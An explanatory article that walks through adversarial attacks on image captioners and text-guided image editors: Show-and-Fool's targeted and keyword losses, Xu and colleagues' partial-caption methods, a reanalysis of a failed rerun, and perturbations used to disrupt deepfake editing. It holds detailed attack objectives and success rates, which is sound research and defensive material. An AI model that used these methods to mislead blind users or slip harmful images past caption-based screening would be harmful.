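# Adversarial attacks on image captioning and language-based image editing

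## What do captioning and text-guided editing systems do, and what counts as an attack on them?

An image captioning system, or captioner, takes a picture and returns a sentence about it. Given a photograph of a street, it might return "a red bus parked next to a building". A language-based editing system, or editor, takes a picture and a sentence and returns a changed picture. Given the same photograph and "make the bus blue", it returns the street with a blue bus. Both are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations whose constants (the parameters) come from training on examples.

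Both share a weakness that researchers first noticed in image classifiers, networks that give a picture one label from a fixed list. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a deliberately computed change, too small for a person to notice, can change a network's answer to almost anything. It called these altered pictures "adversarial examples". The definition has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates it with a picture of a panda and a near-identical copy that the network labels wrongly. The change itself is called the perturbation. It is easy to tell when an attack on a classifier has worked, because the label is either right or wrong, but judging a sentence or an edited picture takes more care.

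Who could be harmed by an attack depends on the system. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) cites helping visually impaired people as a reason to build captioners, and a blind reader cannot check a caption against the picture. A platform that screens uploads by their machine-written captions could let a violent picture through if an attack makes the caption mention a cake. Attacks on editors can also protect people. *Disrupting Deepfakes* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2020) addresses the editing of people's photos without their consent, including the use of celebrities' faces in explicit videos. It uses perturbations as a defence: the owner alters a photo slightly before posting it, and the editor then fails on it. This is still an attack on the editor, so "attacker" in this literature can mean someone protecting their own photos.

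### How a captioner writes a sentence

Most of the early attacks targeted a design by Vinyals and colleagues. An encoder, in their case a convolutional network already trained to classify images, turns the image into a list of numbers (features). A decoder then produces one word at a time, beginning with a special start word and ending when it produces a special stop word. Their decoder was an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from each word to the next. It received the image features only once, before the first word. Feeding the image in again at every step made the captions worse, because the network could pick up noise in the image. A perturbation can therefore affect the caption only through that single list of features.

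The probability of a whole caption S for an image I follows from the chain rule:

log p(S | I) = Σₜ log p(Sₜ | I, S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

Each probability is for the next word given the image and all the words so far, and adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If "a" has probability 0.5 as the first word, "dog" has 0.4 after "a", and the stop word has 0.2 after "a dog", the caption "a dog" has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04.

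The captioner computes word probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each word in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if a three-word vocabulary has logits of 2.0 for "dog", 1.0 for "cat" and 0.1 for "cake", the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. If a perturbation raises the logit of "cat" to 2.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.59 and that of "dog" drops to 0.36, so the captioner writes "cat" instead of "dog".

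Greedy search takes the top word at each step. Vinyals and colleagues instead used beam search, keeping the 20 best partial sentences at each step, which raised their BLEU score (explained below) by about two points.

The parts of a captioning system have changed a good deal since. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, trace the move from convolutional encoders to vision transformers and from LSTMs to transformer decoders, and then to large vision-language models that write captions as one task among many. These systems still convert an image into features and generate text piece by piece.

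### How an editor changes a picture

*Language-Based Image Editing with Recurrent Attentive Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2017) defined an editor as a system that takes an image and text and produces a new image, whereas a captioner takes only an image and produces text. Their system had an image encoder, a text encoder, a module that fuses the image and text features, and a decoder that turns the result into a picture. It handled only segmentation (marking which region the text refers to) and colouring. Given a grey flower and a sentence about red petals, it had to colour the petals red and choose a plausible green for the leaves, which the sentence didn't mention. An editor always has to fill in some details that the user didn't specify, and an attacker can exploit that freedom.

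Many early editors were conditional GANs. In a generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced, a generator G makes images from random numbers z, while a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image x came from the real training data. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. Training alternates between the two networks, which pull one quantity in opposite directions:

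min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The conditional version gives both networks an extra input. In an editor, that input can be the source image, the text, or a fixed attribute such as "blond hair".

Diffusion editors learn to remove noise. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which an encoder first compresses the image into a smaller array z₀, the latent. Training mixes in random noise ε according to zₜ = √αₜ z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) ε, so at αₜ = 0.25 the latent is multiplied by 0.5 and the noise by about 0.87. The network learns to predict ε from the noisy latent, the step t and the text. To make a picture, the editor starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in steps, then a decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

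An editor also needs the source photo. *SEDiT* (2026) describes the prevailing method, which places the compressed source image next to the noisy one in a single sequence. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the text and source-image entries stay fixed while the target entries change at each step, and that attention, a learned weighting, lets every entry influence every other. These newer models predict the direction from noise to image rather than the noise itself. According to *Instruction-Based Video Editing by Repurposing an Image Editing Model* (2026), the current editor Qwen-Image-Edit takes in the photo twice, once as compressed patches, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, and once through a vision-language model that reads it together with the instruction. A perturbation to the photo can therefore reach the editor through either route.

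He et al. also found that current editors make unrequested changes even without an attack. Qwen-Image-Edit altered the tone of a portrait in one example and moved an elephant in another. An unrequested change therefore does not prove that an attack occurred. A fair test compares the outputs for the clean and perturbed photos, using the same instruction and starting noise.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

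The "adversarial" in "generative adversarial network" refers to a training method. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in their original paper that people were already confusing it with adversarial examples. GAN training sets two networks against each other and updates the parameters of both. An attack usually begins after training, when the parameters are fixed. The attacker changes the pixels instead, typically by computing the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel value changed slightly.

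Training against a discriminator does not by itself protect a generator from an attacker who perturbs its inputs. The discriminator judges pictures that the generator made from ordinary inputs, so standard training does not prepare the generator for perturbed ones. Ruiz and colleagues attacked four trained GAN systems for altering images, using a multi-step attack that changed each pixel value by at most 0.05. The attack visibly spoiled the output for every test image on StarGAN, pix2pixHD and CycleGAN. On GANimation it spoiled 35% of outputs, which rose to 94% when the cap was doubled.

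"Adversarial training" is also the name of a defence in which developers add attacked images to the training data. Ruiz and colleagues tried this on StarGAN, and the share of spoiled outputs under a ten-step attack fell from 100% to 88%. Blurring the input as well brought it down to 37%, even though the attacker knew about the blur.

### Size, access and aim

A perturbation δ is a long list of changes, one per colour value. Two measures of its size dominate:

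L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)

L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

L2 combines the changes across the whole picture, while L-infinity measures only the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many values change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, caution that no such distance perfectly matches human perception.

Readers need to know the pixel scale to compare these norms between papers, and for L2 they also need the image size, because L2 grows with it. Carlini and Wagner scale pixel values from 0 to 1. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Show-and-Fool, the first attack of this kind on neural captioners. It scales pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles both norms for the same visible change. If every colour value in a 300 by 300 picture changes by one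 level out of 255, L-infinity is 0.004 and L2 is about 2.0 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.008 and 4.1 on the −1-to-1 scale. In a 32 by 32 thumbnail, the same one-level change gives an L2 of only 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute exact gradients, while a black-box attacker has only the model's outputs. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box attacks into those that send many queries and adjust the input according to the outputs, and those that build the perturbation on a substitute model in the hope that it also works on the target. Grey-box attacks fall in between, but the term is used in different ways. Dai and colleagues use it for partial knowledge of the model, whereas Ruiz and colleagues use it for an attacker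 who knows the model completely but not the preprocessing, such as blur. Partial knowledge is common in practice because developers reuse components. For example, the open vision-language models BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 all have the same type of image encoder.

A perturbation transfers when it is made on one model and also works on another. Transfer makes an attack on a closed commercial system plausible, and *Intriguing properties of neural networks* had already found it between classifiers with different designs and training data. The test has to be looser for captioners, because two captioners often describe even an untouched photo in different words. Chen and colleagues' Show-and-Fool paper therefore counts a transfer as successful if the second captioner writes a sentence similar to the target caption.

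The aim matters too. A targeted attack seeks one particular output y*. With M for the model and L for a measure of how far the output is from the target, the attacker solves

minimise L(M(x + δ), y*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is the original image and ε the size limit. An untargeted attack pushes the output away from the correct one and accepts whatever comes. For an editor the target can be a picture. Ruiz and colleagues tried pushing outputs towards plain black or white, and also towards the unedited input, so that the system simply handed the photo back.

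### Why a sentence is a harder target than a label

A classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, chooses among 1,000 answers, whereas a captioner with a vocabulary of 10,000 words could in principle produce 10⁴⁰ different ten-word strings. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but an enormous number still make sense, and a targeted attack has to make the captioner produce a particular one.

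A photo can also have many correct captions. "A stop sign on a street corner" and "a red traffic sign beside the road" can describe the same photo, so an attack that only changes one into the other has failed.

The words in a caption also depend on one another. Even if they didn't, and an attacker had a 95% chance of getting each word right, a ten-word target would be entirely correct only 60% of the time. In a real captioner, one wrong word also changes the context for every word after it. But correct words can make later ones easier to produce. For example, once the decoder has written "a brown teddy", the word "bear" depends little on the image.

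Chen and colleagues tested whether a label attack would work on a captioner. Using two attack methods, they perturbed 800 ImageNet photos so that the classification network serving as the captioner's encoder gave a chosen wrong label every time, then ran the photos through the full captioner. They counted an attack as successful if the caption contained any word from the target label or its broader categories, so "food" counted for "broccoli". Even by this loose standard, the two methods succeeded only 22% and 35% of the time. This shows that label attacks transfer poorly to captioners, but because neither method took the decoder into account, it isn't evidence that a captioner would resist an attack designed for it.

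### Scoring an attack on a captioner

Most of these experiments use MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes from the photo site Flickr. For *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), Chen, Fang and colleagues paid online workers to write at least five captions per image for 82,783 training, 40,504 validation and 40,775 test images. The survey *From Show to Tell* (2021) describes it as the most commonly used captioning dataset, and Dai and colleagues still list it among the usual datasets for attacks on vision-language models. Success rates measured on its pictures of people, animals and household objects may not hold for medical scans or screenshots.

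The strictest measure of a targeted attack is exact match, which counts the attack as a success only if the caption equals the target word for word. Other scores give partial credit. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, computes the share of the caption's word sequences, from one to four words long, that also occur in a reference sentence. It combines the shares for each length in a geometric mean and penalises captions shorter than the reference. When BLEU is used to score a targeted attack, the reference is the attacker's sentence instead of the usual human caption.

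Suppose the target is "a dog sleeping on a sofa". For the output "a dog sleeping on a car", the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that also appear in the target are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, which gives a BLEU-4 score of 0.76. "A puppy asleep on a couch" is much closer in meaning but scores zero because it has no three-word run in common with the target. METEOR partly corrects this by also matching synonyms, such as "couch" and "sofa", and words with the same stem. It measures both how much of the caption matches the target and how much of the target the caption covers, and it lowers the score if the matching words are scattered.

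Neither score has a natural pass mark. Chen and colleagues, the COCO team, scored one human caption for each test image against five others and got a BLEU-4 of only 0.217 and a METEOR of 0.252. With forty references, the scores rose to 0.471 and 0.335, so they depend about as much on the number of references as on the quality of the caption. Sarto and colleagues compared automatic scores with expert ratings of captions and found a rank correlation of 0.31 for BLEU-4 and 0.42 for METEOR, compared with 0.58 for the best newer metric. They also warn that the older scores may become less reliable on the longer, more detailed captions that current models write.

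## How can a small change to an image force a chosen caption?

To force a chosen caption, a white-box attacker computes the gradient of that caption's probability, changes all the image's colour values slightly to raise the probability, and repeats this about a thousand times. In *Show-and-Fool*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) worked out how to do this against Show-and-Tell, the captioner of Vinyals and colleagues. In one of their examples, an altered photo of a stop sign gets the caption "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed", although a person still sees only the stop sign.

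### The objective

The attack looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise c · loss(I + δ) + ‖δ‖₂², with every value of I + δ between −1 and 1

Here I is the original image, and the loss falls as the captioner gets closer to producing the target caption. The second term is the squared L2 norm of the perturbation. The constant c sets how much extra change to the image the attacker will accept for a given improvement in the loss. Carlini and Wagner had already used an objective of this form to attack classifiers.

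The limits are there because colour values on this scale must stay between −1 and 1. Carlini and Wagner describe problems with two ways of clipping, which means setting any value outside the range to the nearest limit. Clipping after every step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps. Building the clipping into the loss avoids this, but a value far past the limit can get stuck there, because small changes to it no longer affect the image and its gradient is zero.

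Their solution, which Chen and colleagues adopted, is a change of variables. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The attacker computes y = arctanh(I), writes the perturbed image as tanh(y + w), and searches over w, which can take any value at all. For a mid-grey value of 0, y is also 0, and w = 0.5 moves the value to 0.46. For a bright value of 0.9, y is 1.47, and the same w moves it only to 0.96. Even w = 5 would leave it just short of 1. (A value of exactly 1 would need an infinite y, so Carlini and Wagner stretch the range very slightly.)

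Choosing c takes trial and error. If c is too small, the optimization leaves the image almost untouched and the attack fails, and if it is too large, the image changes more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner's attack on a handwritten-digit classifier rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when it was above 1, but the perturbations grew as c increased. Chen and colleagues start at c = 1 and multiply by ten until the attack works. They then try values between those that failed and those that worked, for five rounds in all. Each round runs 1,000 steps of Adam, a standard gradient method, and takes about 38 seconds on one graphics card, so a full search takes roughly three minutes per image.

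### Two losses for a whole sentence

The most direct loss is the negative log probability of the target caption S:

loss = −Σₜ log p(Sₜ | I + δ, S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁)

When computing this sum, the attacker feeds the decoder the earlier words of the target caption, even if the captioner would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) uses the same sum to attack current vision-language models, with the user's question as an additional input. It explains that without teacher forcing, the attacker would have to compute exact gradients through the model's own word-by-word writing, which would be slow and impossible to run in parallel.

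Chen and colleagues used a different loss for their main results. Let zₜ(k) be the logit of word k at position t, and let m be a margin, which they set to 1:

loss = Σₜ max{ −m, (best rival logit at t) − zₜ(Sₜ) }

The best rival is the highest-scoring word other than the target word. Each term is positive while the target word scores below its best rival and negative once it scores higher. When its lead reaches m, the term stays at −m and no longer affects the gradient, so further steps act only on target words whose lead is still below m. Losses with this flat section are called hinge losses.

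Suppose a target has three words, with these logits:

| Position | Target word | Best rival | Rival minus target | Term with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The total is −0.3, which looks like success, but the second word still has a lower logit than its rival. The captioner would write the rival there, and the logits for position 3 would then change, because they were computed as if the second word were correct. An attacker therefore has to check every word. For n words, the total alone proves success only if it is below −(n − 1)m, which is −2 in this example, because one failed word contributes at least 0 and each of the others at least −m.

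If every term is negative, greedy search will always write the target. The first target word has the top score, so the decoder picks it and continues from there, and the same happens for each later word. Beam search may not write the target, because it compares the scores of whole sentences. For example, suppose the first word is "a" with probability 0.5 or "two" with probability 0.4. The most likely word after "a" is "dog", with probability 0.3, and the most likely word after "two" is "dogs", with probability 0.9. Greedy search would write "a dog", which has probability 0.15, but beam search would choose "two dogs", which has probability 0.36.

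Chen and colleagues justify using logits by pointing out that the derivative of a word's probability p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p), which almost vanishes when p is close to 0 or 1. Defensive distillation, a defence for classifiers, pushes probabilities to those extremes, which leaves an attacker without a usable gradient. The hinge loss avoids this problem because its slope with respect to the logits is constant until the word is far enough ahead. The argument is weaker against the log-probability loss than against using p itself, because the derivative of log p is 1 − p, which is close to 1 for the unlikely words that an attacker needs to raise. The log-probability loss should therefore cause trouble only when the computer rounds a tiny probability to zero.

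### Asking for keywords only

An attacker may not care about the exact sentence as long as it contains "dog" or "gun". For keywords K₁, K₂ and so on, Chen and colleagues take the smallest hinge term over all positions and add up these minimums:

loss = Σⱼ minₜ max{ −m, (best rival logit at t) − zₜ(Kⱼ) }

Because of the minimum, each keyword has to be the highest-scoring word at only one position, wherever that is easiest. The attack has no target sentence to feed to the decoder, so it starts with the caption of the original image. Every five steps, it replaces the caption it feeds in with a new one generated from the current image, so the keywords and the sentence around them develop together.

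Two or more keywords can compete for the same position in the caption. Suppose the attacker wants "dog" and "cat". At the second position, "dog" has a logit of 6.0, "cat" has 5.8 and no other word is above 3. At the fifth position, "cat" has 2.0 and a rival has 4.0. The smallest term for "cat" is then 0.2, at the second position, and the smallest for "dog" is −0.2, at the same position. The total is zero, but only one word can fill that position, and raising the logit of "cat" there would only replace "dog" with "cat".

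Chen and colleagues fix this with a gate that acts at any position where one keyword already has the top score, replacing the other keywords' terms there with a very large constant. In the example, this rules out the second position for "cat". Its smallest term is now the 2.0 at the fifth position, so the gradient begins to raise the score of "cat" there. With this loss, an attack on a photo of a cake using the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee" produced the caption "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee".

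### How well it worked

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 random images from the COCO validation set. Each image's target was the caption Show-and-Tell had generated for another random validation image. They also took the keywords from such captions, leaving out words like "a" and "the". They counted an exact-caption attack as a success only if the new caption matched the target exactly, and a keyword attack only if the caption contained every keyword.

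| Target | Success, hinge loss | Average L2 | Success, log-probability loss | Average L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact caption | 95.8% | 2.21 | 95.4% | 1.86 |
| 1 keyword | 97.1% | 1.59 | 99.2% | 1.31 |
| 2 keywords | 97.5% | 2.36 | 96.9% | 2.02 |
| 3 keywords | 96.0% | 2.63 | 95.7% | 2.12 |

These are very high rates. The two label attacks had managed only 22.4% and 34.5%, by a looser standard.

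The choice of loss made almost no difference to success, but the log-probability loss needed smaller perturbations than the hinge loss on logits in every comparison. Carlini and Wagner had found the reverse for classifiers. Chen and colleagues still recommend the hinge loss for testing captioners in general, because some captioners may have defences that flatten the gradient.

The perturbations are tiny. Show-and-Tell's encoder takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, and at that size an L2 of 2.2 on the −1-to-1 scale corresponds to a typical change of about half a level out of 255. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so saving an adversarial image rounds its values. Carlini and Wagner rounded their adversarial images and counted only the attacks that still worked. *Show-and-Fool* doesn't mention rounding, so some of its successful attacks might fail once the images are saved.

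The 4.2% of exact-caption attacks that failed still failed when c was increased. For these attacks, increasing c from 1 to 10 raised the METEOR score against the target caption from 0.258 to 0.407. Increasing it further to 10,000 made the perturbation about seven times larger, with an L2 of 23.3, but METEOR was 0.399. However, 83% of the failed three-keyword attacks had at least one of the keywords in the caption at c = 10.

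The main limitation of these results is the choice of target captions. A captioner trained on COCO learns a particular kind of sentence, and Chen and colleagues considered it infeasible to force, for example, a negative sentence if the training captions had none. They therefore used only captions that Show-and-Tell had already written for other photos. The 95.8% success rate applies to captions of that kind and is little evidence of how well the attack works with sentences that an attacker makes up.

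### Fixing some words and leaving others open

A keyword attack cannot control where a word appears. In *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) wanted to control word positions without specifying the whole sentence. Their targets are partial captions such as "a ___ riding a horse", which fix the words at some positions and leave gaps at the others. The captioner may fill these gaps, which they call latent words, with anything.

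The probability of a partial caption is the sum over all possible fillings. Writing F for the fixed words and G for the words in the gaps, the attacker solves

maximise log Σ_G p(F, G | I + δ) − λ‖δ‖₂²

Increasing λ makes the perturbation smaller, the opposite of increasing c. The sum is hard to compute because, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, three gaps can be filled in 10¹² ways.

Xu and colleagues offer two ways around this. One is expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for problems with missing information, which alternates between two steps:

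1. In the expectation step, the attacker holds the perturbation fixed and gives every candidate word for a gap a weight, based on how probable the captioner finds it. For "a ___ riding a horse", the weights might be 0.5 for "man", 0.3 for "woman" and 0.1 for "dog".
2. In the maximization step, the attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the weighted sum of log probabilities, here 0.5 times that of "a man riding a horse", plus 0.3 times that of "a woman riding a horse", and so on, minus the penalty for the size of the perturbation.

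This works because the weighted sum, plus a term that depends only on the weights, is a lower bound on the log probability of the partial caption, which the attacker wants to increase. Raising the bound raises the minimum value that the log probability can take. To keep the sum short, Xu and colleagues use only the three most likely words for each gap, which cuts the number of possible fillings from 10¹² to 27. They alternate the steps up to 50 times.

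In the update that Xu and colleagues derive, the weights in the expectation step depend only on the words before the gap. This is a weakness because in a strict version they would depend on all the fixed words, including those after the gap. For "a ___ of people", the step would favour whatever usually follows "a", and would give "group" no extra weight for fitting "of people".

The alternative is a structural support vector machine (SVM), a method that tries to score the right answer above the best wrong one by a margin. The attacker first fills the target caption's open positions with the captioner's most likely words, then searches for the highest-scoring rival sentence, adding a bonus ζ to a rival's score for every fixed position where it differs from the target. The attacker then changes the image to raise the log probability of the completed target and lower that of the rival, and repeats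 the process. The bonus acts like the margin in Chen and colleagues' hinge loss, since the rival keeps affecting the attack until the target's log probability exceeds the rival's by more than ζ for each differing word.

Xu and colleagues tested both methods on 1,000 COCO images with five target captions each, blanking out random words to make the partial targets. They always kept the first word, which was usually "a". On Show-Attend-and-Tell, a captioner similar to Show-and-Tell but with attention, they got the following results, with L2 on the 0-to-1 scale:

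| Gaps | Success, EM | Average L2 | Success, SVM | Average L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 4.28 | 98.1% | 5.17 |
| 1 | 91.5% | 4.50 | 91.3% | 5.46 |
| 2 | 75.9% | 4.69 | 84.7% | 5.71 |
| 3 | 56.0% | 4.86 | 75.3% | 5.87 |

Success falls as the number of gaps grows, steeply for EM. Xu and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about the words in the gaps, which spreads to the fixed words after them. Even so, a partial target should be easier to hit than a complete one, because any image that produces the complete caption also satisfies every partial version of it. An attacker could put the deleted words back, run the ordinary attack, and expect to succeed about 99% of the time. The drop to 56.0% is therefore a failure of the search rather than a sign that the captioner resists partial captions. With three gaps, EM still got 80% of the fixed words into the right places on average.

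Examples of failed SVM attacks support this reading. The *Supplementary Material* by Xu, Wu and colleagues shows one with the target "A ___ of people playing ___ game of soccer". The captioner produced "A small of people playing soccer in a field". "Small" commonly follows "a" but cannot come before "of people". Then "soccer" filled the second gap because "playing soccer" is a common phrase, which left no natural place for "game of soccer". The SVM method also fills its gaps from left to right.

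However, when only one word besides the opening "a" was fixed and the rest were gaps, EM succeeded 89.1% of the time, with a smaller average L2 of 3.03, and the SVM succeeded 85.0% of the time. EM was slower, taking 95 seconds per complete caption compared with 28 for the SVM.

### Did Show-and-Fool get its mathematics wrong?

Xu and colleagues criticised the mathematical reasoning behind the earlier attack. The log probability of a word is its logit minus a normaliser, which is the logarithm of the sum of e to the power of each logit in the vocabulary. *Show-and-Fool* calls this normaliser a constant and concludes that maximising the probability of the caption amounts to maximising the sum of its words' logits. But the perturbation changes every logit, and so changes the normaliser too.

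An attacker who raises the target word's logit can still lower its probability if a rival word's logit rises more. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, and the target has a logit of 2 and its rival 1. The target's probability is then 0.73. If a perturbation raises the target's logit to 3 and the rival's to 5, the target's probability drops to 0.12.

The error does not affect the main results, though. The hinge loss uses the difference between two logits at the same position. Both words have the same normaliser, so it cancels, and the difference in logits equals the difference in log probabilities whatever the perturbation does. The log-probability loss keeps the normaliser in full, so neither of the losses behind the success rates of 95.8% and 95.4% requires it to be constant. The criticism applies only to maximising raw logits, which Chen and colleagues mention before replacing it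 with the hinge loss.

Xu and colleagues also object that the hinge loss compares words one position at a time, on the assumption that the earlier words match the target, whereas their SVM compares whole sentences. The difference matters when each word of the target "a dog" outscores the alternatives at its position but the whole caption scores lower than "two dogs". In practice the SVM loses part of this advantage because it builds the competing caption greedily from left to right, so it could also miss "two dogs".

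### A rerun that reached only 65.9%

Xu and colleagues then ran all the methods on Show-and-Tell with complete captions as targets. The hinge loss of Show-and-Fool produced the exact caption 65.9% of the time, far below the 95.8% in the original paper. Maximising raw logits did so 52.3% of the time, EM 71.3% and the SVM 50.0%.

EM's lead is weak evidence that it is the better method. With no gaps to fill in the caption, the expectation step does nothing, and the maximization step minimises the caption's negative log probability plus a penalty on squared L2. This is the same as the log-probability loss from *Show-and-Fool*, which did about as well as the hinge loss in the original experiments. EM also used larger perturbations in the rerun, with an average L2 of 2.35 compared with 1.74 for the hinge loss. Xu and colleagues say the comparison doesn't clearly show which method is better.

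The drop from 95.8% to 65.9% is harder to explain. One possible cause is the checkpoint, the particular set of trained parameters. EM reached 44.0% on the Show-and-Tell model that Xu and colleagues had trained themselves and 71.3% on the checkpoint in the rerun, and they conclude that checkpoints affect the results. But they also changed λ from 0.1 to 1 between those experiments, so the checkpoint may not account for the whole difference. Chen and colleagues released a trained model with their code, and if the rerun used the same parameters as the original experiments, a difference in checkpoints can't explain the drop.

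The trade-off constant, c, is another possible explanation. The original attack searched for a suitable c for each image, whereas the rerun fixed it at 1 for all of them. Such settings can greatly affect the success rate. When Xu and colleagues varied λ for EM on Show-Attend-and-Tell, the success rate was 99.3% at λ = 0.1, 94.0% at λ = 1 and 41.3% at λ = 10.

However, a fixed constant alone doesn't explain the sizes of the perturbations well. If too little weight on the loss had caused the failures, the perturbations should have been small, but they were larger than in the original, with an average L2 of 1.74 compared with 1.11 once both are on the 0-to-1 scale (the original figure covers successful attacks only). The margin may be the cause. Chen and colleagues set it to 1, but the rerun used 10,000, the default in the released code. With a margin that large, the hinge never goes flat, so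 the attack keeps raising the scores of target words that already rank first instead of concentrating on those that don't. For their own SVM, Xu and colleagues found that with λ at 1, raising the bonus ζ from 0.5 to 10 cut success from 91.6% to 80.3%.

The target captions may also have differed. Chen and colleagues used captions written by the model they were attacking. Xu and colleagues say that the rerun used their existing set of 5,000 target captions. If so, their own Show-and-Tell model had written them, and some may have been unnatural for the checkpoint under attack. None of these causes has been established. Running the released code on one checkpoint, with the search over c on and off and with margins of 1 and 10,000, would distinguish between most of them.

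### What the attacks revealed about captioners

An attack that can push a captioner towards any sentence can also show which sentences the captioner cannot write. Xu and colleagues used EM to target passive sentences and relative clauses (phrases like "that is sitting on a table"). They tested Show-and-Tell, Show-Attend-and-Tell and a captioner trained by reinforcement learning. Only Show-Attend-and-Tell produced the passive, and none produced the relative clause. They conclude that captioners, having learned mostly from active sentences, lack the flexibility of human writers.

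That conclusion goes too far. The paper describes the experiment as a simple test and illustrates each style with a single example. Show-and-Tell can also write relative clauses without any attack. In *Show-and-Fool*, its caption for an untouched photo is "A cake that is sitting on a table", and another begins "A passenger train that is pulling into a station". A failed attack may mean that the captioner can't produce the sentence, or only that the search didn't find the right perturbation.

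Researchers also disagree about untargeted attacks. When Xu and colleagues lowered the probability that Show-Attend-and-Tell assigned to the original caption, the model produced ungrammatical strings of words. They argue that every meaningful caption is surrounded by a great many meaningless ones, so an attack without a target caption usually produces nonsense. A classifier, by contrast, always outputs a valid label. They take the ungrammatical captions as evidence that captioning models haven't learned grammar very well, and they see no point in counting how many captions an untargeted attack changes.

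Chen and colleagues had run untargeted attacks on Show-and-Tell with a hinge loss, and the captions in their examples are fluent. The captioner described a pizza as "A couple of umbrellas that are sitting in the grass" and a baseball game as "A couple of elephants walking down a dirt road". The two experiments used different captioners and different losses. The hinge loss stops falling once another word outscores each original word by a set margin. Xu and colleagues' loss keeps falling as long as the original caption becomes less probable, which may drive the captioner further from normal sentences. At c = 1, Chen and colleagues' attack cut the BLEU-4 score against the original captions to 0.10, but that score doesn't show whether the new captions are fluent, because a fluent sentence about elephants and a string of gibberish would both score close to zero against a caption about baseball.

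## Does attention make a captioner easier or harder to fool?

Show-and-Tell gives its decoder one list of features for the whole image. Many later captioners use attention, which gives the decoder a different mix of image regions for each word. Attention could make an attack harder, because a perturbation in a region with little weight may have no effect. It could also make an attack easier, because the image can influence the caption again at every word. The evidence so far suggests that attention makes attacks easier, but no experiment has separated its effect from those of the other design changes that came with it.

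### How soft attention works

Attention needs features that belong to particular places in the image. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Knowing When to Look*, take them from the encoder's last convolutional layer, whose output is a grid of 7 by 7 positions. Each of the 49 regions has its own feature list, v₁ to v₄₉. For each word, the captioner computes

zᵢ = w · tanh(W_v vᵢ + W_g h)

αᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

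c = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

Here h is the decoder's hidden state, a list of numbers that depends on the words so far. The parameters w, W_v and W_g are learned. The score zᵢ measures how relevant region i is to the next word. The softmax turns the scores into weights αᵢ that add up to 1, and the context c is the weighted average of the region features. Show-Attend-and-Tell, the captioner that introduced spatial attention, is similar but computes the weights from the previous step's hidden state.

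Suppose there are only three regions, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An attacker can change the context by altering the first region's features, which make up two thirds of the context, or by altering the weights. If a perturbation raises the third region's score from 0 to 3, its weight rises from 0.09 to 0.67.

Attention is called soft when every image region keeps some weight. The weights change smoothly with the image, so a white-box attacker can compute gradients through them, just as they can through the rest of the network.

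### Words that need little from the image

Lu and colleagues' paper includes the caption "A white bird perched on top of a red stop sign". A captioner needs the image to choose "bird" or "red", but after "a red stop" it can easily guess "sign" from the text alone. Ordinary soft attention can't represent this difference, because its weights over the image regions add up to 1 for every word, even "of".

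Lu and colleagues therefore added an alternative to the image, which they call the visual sentinel. It comes from the LSTM's memory m:

g = σ(W_x x + W_h h′)

s = g ⊙ tanh(m)

In these formulas, x is the decoder's current input and h′ is its previous hidden state. σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The sentinel s is thus a filtered copy of the decoder's memory.

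The sentinel gets a score of its own, z_s = w · tanh(W_s s + W_g h), which joins the 49 region scores in a single softmax. The sentinel's share of the total weight is the gate β, and the mixed context is

ĉ = βs + (1 − β)c

The captioner then adds h to ĉ, multiplies the sum by another learned matrix, W_p, and applies a softmax to get the probability of each word. The mixed context contains only image regions when β = 0 and only the sentinel when β = 1. β reaches 0.9 when the exponential of the sentinel's score is nine times the sum of the exponentials of the 49 region scores.

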